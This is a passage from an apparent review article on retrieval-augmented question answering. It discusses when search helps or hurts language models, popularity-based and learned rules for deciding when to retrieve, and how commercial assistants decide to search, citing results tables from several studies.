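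Nguyen and colleagues suggest that searching strengthens the most familiar association with a riddle's keywords. A Kenyan riddle in Swahili asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express", and the answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi. Several models overlooked the word "home" and answered with the Uganda Railway, which the nickname refers to. The explanation fits how retrievers score passages, since a riddle's keywords are chosen to point away from the answer. But several models made this mistake and only one configuration in the study could search, so the example does not show that searching caused it. The 11.8-point loss is also based on one model answering each riddle once.

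Search helps when the answer is recent and a page states it. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. With web search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%.

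That gain came mostly from search replacing abstentions with correct answers. Without search, GPT-5 mini chose the option "not enough information" on half of the questions and Grok 4 Fast on 70%, and the scoring counted these as incorrect. When GPT-5 mini did answer, it was right 72% of the time, which suggests that it could infer some answers from the wording or the options.

Retrieval can help or hurt a frontier model, depending on the quality of the search tool. In Hu and colleagues' tests on fast-changing facts, GPT-5.4 gained from only one of the four search tools.

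*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) lists three uses for which models still need retrieval: knowledge-intensive applications, personal or private information, and real-time knowledge. Closed-book accuracy on private documents is close to zero, so retrieval can spoil almost no right answers. The risk is that retrieval leads a model to give a confident wrong answer when it would otherwise have abstained, and closed-book accuracy is a poor guide to that risk.

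### Rules based on popularity

A system could use retrieval just for the questions where it is likely to help. Mallen and colleagues retrieved passages only for questions about less popular subjects and had the model answer the rest from memory. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of calling GPT-3, because prompts without retrieved passages are shorter.

Maekawa and colleagues used both of their counts to decide when to retrieve. Under their rule, the model retrieves when the subject is rare and the relation is seldom stated about it, and otherwise answers from memory. They set the cut-offs separately for each relation, using half of the WiTQA questions, and tested the rule on the other half. It improved accuracy by 7.7% for Llama-2-70B, 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4 over the baselines of always retrieving with BM25 and never retrieving. With the rule, GPT-4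 retrieved for 27.7% of questions and Llama-2-70B for 43.0%.

The rule would be hard to apply outside such a test. Using it requires identifying the subject and relation in a question, which is easy when the question was written from a database entry and harder when it combines several facts. The rule also assumes that Wikipedia's coverage resembles the model's training data, and developers of commercial models do not disclose that data. Finally, the researchers built the rule around BM25. Skipping retrieval would help on fewer questions with a retriever like BGE, which in every group found the answer more often than the models recalled it.

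### Predicting the gain for each question

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict the effect of retrieval for each question directly. They define the gain as

gain = log( quality of the answer with retrieval / quality of the closed-book answer )

A positive gain means that retrieval improved the answer. The researchers measured an answer's quality by how similar it was to the reference, using three scoring models. They tested two readers, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated the correlation between predicted and true gains, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

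Predictors that used only the question and statistics about the collection, such as how rare the question's words were, were almost useless, with correlations of roughly 0 to 0.1. Statistics on the retriever's scores did slightly better. A small language model trained to use the question and the top five passages reached 0.12 to 0.50, depending on the dataset and the quality measure. The best predictor also used both finished answers, one written with the passages and one without, and reached 0.45 to 0.89.

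That predictor takes a lot of computation because the reader has to write two answers to deliver one. To reduce this, the researchers trained small add-ons that estimate the quality of each answer from the reader's internal state just before it starts writing. This approach reached correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 and avoided 82% to 95% of the text generation.

They then used the predictions to choose between the two answers. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Falcon3-10B with BM25, with GPT-4o judging the answers:

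| How the system chose | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used retrieval | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always used retrieval | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Prediction from the passages | 49.5 | 52.9 | 77.0 |
| Prediction from both answers | 49.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Prediction from the reader's internal state | 50.1 | 52.8 | 78.1 |
| Perfect choice | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

Choosing perfectly when to retrieve would have scored 6 to 8 points higher than always retrieving. The trained predictors recovered at most about 30% of that gain, and almost none on HotpotQA. There was even less to gain with E5, a better retriever than BM25, where the internal-state predictor changed Falcon's score by between −0.2 and +0.5 points on the researchers' entailment measure.

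The useful predictors all need the retrieved passages as input, so the search has to run before they can determine whether to use the text. This protects accuracy but saves little retrieval time. Each predictor also needed 24,000 training questions from the same dataset it was tested on, and the version that uses the internal state requires access to the model's weights.

Whether retrieval appeared to hurt also depended on the quality measure. With Llama-3.1-8B and BM25 on TriviaQA, always retrieving raised the score for similarity in meaning from 56.6 to 67.0, but lowered the entailment score, which is based on whether the reference answer implies the reply, from 68.0 to 63.6. A short reference cannot imply the extra details in a longer reply, so answers may lose entailment score for quoting the passages. If so, a system trained to predict that score would learn to skip retrieval on questions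 where it had done no harm.

Differences between the studies may explain why question-only predictors had near-zero results while popularity rules succeeded. Dado and colleagues did not test popularity counts, and a word's rarity is a poor stand-in for what a model knows. For example, "cardinal" is an ordinary word, but *The Cardinal* is an obscure film. WiTQA also deliberately includes facts ranging from famous to obscure, which makes easy decisions more common. Both studies used models that leading systems have since overtaken, and a model that knows more has more to gain from skipping retrieval on the right questions.

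### Showing the model its own draft

Cao and colleagues tried a method that needs no training. The model first answers closed-book, and the system then adds this draft to the prompt with the retrieved passages. This made models less likely to lose a right answer, but it also reduced what they gained from retrieval. A draft can lead a model to keep its mistakes as well as its correct answers. The confidence comparison in ClashEval had a similar drawback. Drafting also adds a generation step for every question.

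By the earlier arithmetic, the draft is more useful to a model that already knows most of the answers. Suppose retrieval corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, and a draft halves both rates. A model with 80% closed-book accuracy then loses 4 points to retrieval instead of 8, but a model with 30% accuracy gains only 11 points instead of 22.

### How commercial models decide to search

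Assistants with a search tool make this decision themselves. Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared their 200 news questions with 200 general-knowledge questions, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. They ran five commercial models with the search tools of their own developers. These are the shares of questions on which three of the models searched, with the news questions split by whether the wording contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent":

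| Model | News, with a time cue | News, no time cue | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched when they needed to and rarely otherwise. Mistral Small correctly answered 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched, but it didn't search on 152 others and chose "not enough information" on 90 of those.

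The comparison between models is rough. Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small were told to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a fault in the test software. The researchers could not tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched, and their search records for Claude 3.5 Haiku were unreliable. Even after searching, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast abstained on about 12% of the news questions, partly because some questions referred to an unnamed article or had a wrong answer key.

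The two sets of questions were also very different. Models answered 98.5% to 99.5% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without searching, so not searching for them saved time and money but could have done little for accuracy. It is harder to decide whether to search for facts that a model half remembers or that may have changed, and the time-cue result suggests a problem with the second kind. For example, a question about how many countries belong to OPEC contains no date, although the answer has changed several times, so a model that relies on the wording to recognise recent facts may answer it from memory.
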